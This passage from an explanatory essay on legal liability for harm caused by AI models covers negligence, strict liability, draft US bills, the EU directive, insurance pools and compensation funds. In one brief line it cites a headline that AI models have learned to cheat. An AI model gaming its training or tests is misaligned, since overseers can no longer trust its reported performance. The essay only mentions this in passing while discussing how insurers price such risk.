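Schneier supports the ruling with an argument much like Shavell's. If companies were liable for their employees' mistakes but not for their AI's, they would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. He cites tests in which Google's summaries were wrong about 10% of the time, which he calculates as 16,000 faulty summaries a second, so some are bound to defame somebody.

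### What Congress is considering

Some US politicians want to go further than California. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

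The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whether or not the developers could have foreseen those actions. An outsider like Hugging Face might therefore not have to argue about foreseeability. But much would depend on the final wording, such as whether a company could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the act was only a discussion draft as of 4 December 2026. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would not override stronger state laws.

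The table compares the rules for a developer whose model does something that nobody foresaw.

| Rule | Does it help her that nobody foresaw the harm? | Main limit for victims |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if a reasonable developer would not have foreseen that kind of harm | They get nothing if she took reasonable care |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Only if the harm is of a different kind from the known danger | Courts may not apply it to AI |
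| EU directive | Only if she proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the country allows that defence | Companies can't claim, and financial loss alone doesn't count |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, in a negligence case, but she can't blame the AI | It creates no new right to compensation |
| Munich ruling | No | It only makes the company stop |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably not | It isn't law |

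### Harm that is larger than the company

The most serious objection to relying on strict liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $30 million safeguard that removes the danger is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, and it won't buy the safeguard if it considers only money. Smaller companies can fail without any catastrophe. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

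Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would add punitive damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose we expect one catastrophe costing $1 trillion for every 1,000 accidents costing $1 million. The company would then owe an extra $1 billion for each small accident, while it still exists and has the money. But nobody can measure that ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they would be 1,000 times.

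Governments could instead require developers to buy insurance, as many do with drivers. An insurer covering unforeseen harms would want to know how a developer tests its models, and could charge less for gradual releases. But insurers are still working out who pays when an AI system misbehaves, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026), and these risks are unusually hard to price.

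Insurers set prices from past losses, so a new kind of failure is hard to price. Failures can also happen all at once. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million fire each year, an insurer can expect about ten fires a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. Suppose instead that 10,000 businesses rely on the same model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fault costs every one of them $1 million. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would face no losses in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

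Insurers would probably respond by limiting how much they pay. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Each operator buys as much private insurance as it can reasonably get, all the operators contribute if an accident costs more, and the law caps the total they pay. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. But the cap would leave some victims of the worst accidents unpaid, and the EU directive doesn't allow such a cap for defective products.

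Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause but rejects the idea that this makes regulation unnecessary. He is right at least about the largest harms, which have to be prevented because nobody can pay for them. Insurance and lawsuits would be little use after a disaster that killed most of the people who might claim.

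### Open models and useful products

Kahn lists restrictions on open-source AI as a possible drawback of strict liability. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor what people do with it, fix every copy or take it back. It may also earn nothing from most users, so it has no income from them to pay for any harm.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such a model into a product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. The exemption may not cover a company that gives a model away to attract customers. Some people would welcome fewer open models. Kahn quotes Altman, whose company competes with open models, predicting that they will cause "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems".

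Kahn also mentions that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Suppose a developer earns $1 each time somebody uses a medical app built on her model, the app's owner earns $20, and each use causes $3 of harm on average. If she has to pay for the harm, she could raise her price to at least $4. Or she could launch her own medical app, keep the $20 and control how people use the model. That might make the app safer, but it would leave fewer independent companies.

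Strict liability can also keep a useful product off the market, because the developer pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to the public, earns its developer $20 million in profit, and causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The developer would lose $10 million a year by releasing it, so she won't, even though the public would be $70 million better off. She could try to charge more, but she can't charge everyone who benefits from a scientific discovery that the model made possible.

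Under negligence she would release the model, and the victims would bear the losses while everyone else benefited. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, argues instead that the risk should move from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues. But if the public gains most of the benefits, it could also share the cost. The United States does this with vaccines, which occasionally injure people however carefully companies make them. Since the late 1980s a small tax on each dose has paid for a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A similar fund could cover AI, but if every developer paid the same rate, a careless one would have no added reason to improve, so the rate would have to rise with the harm that each developer's models had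 caused.
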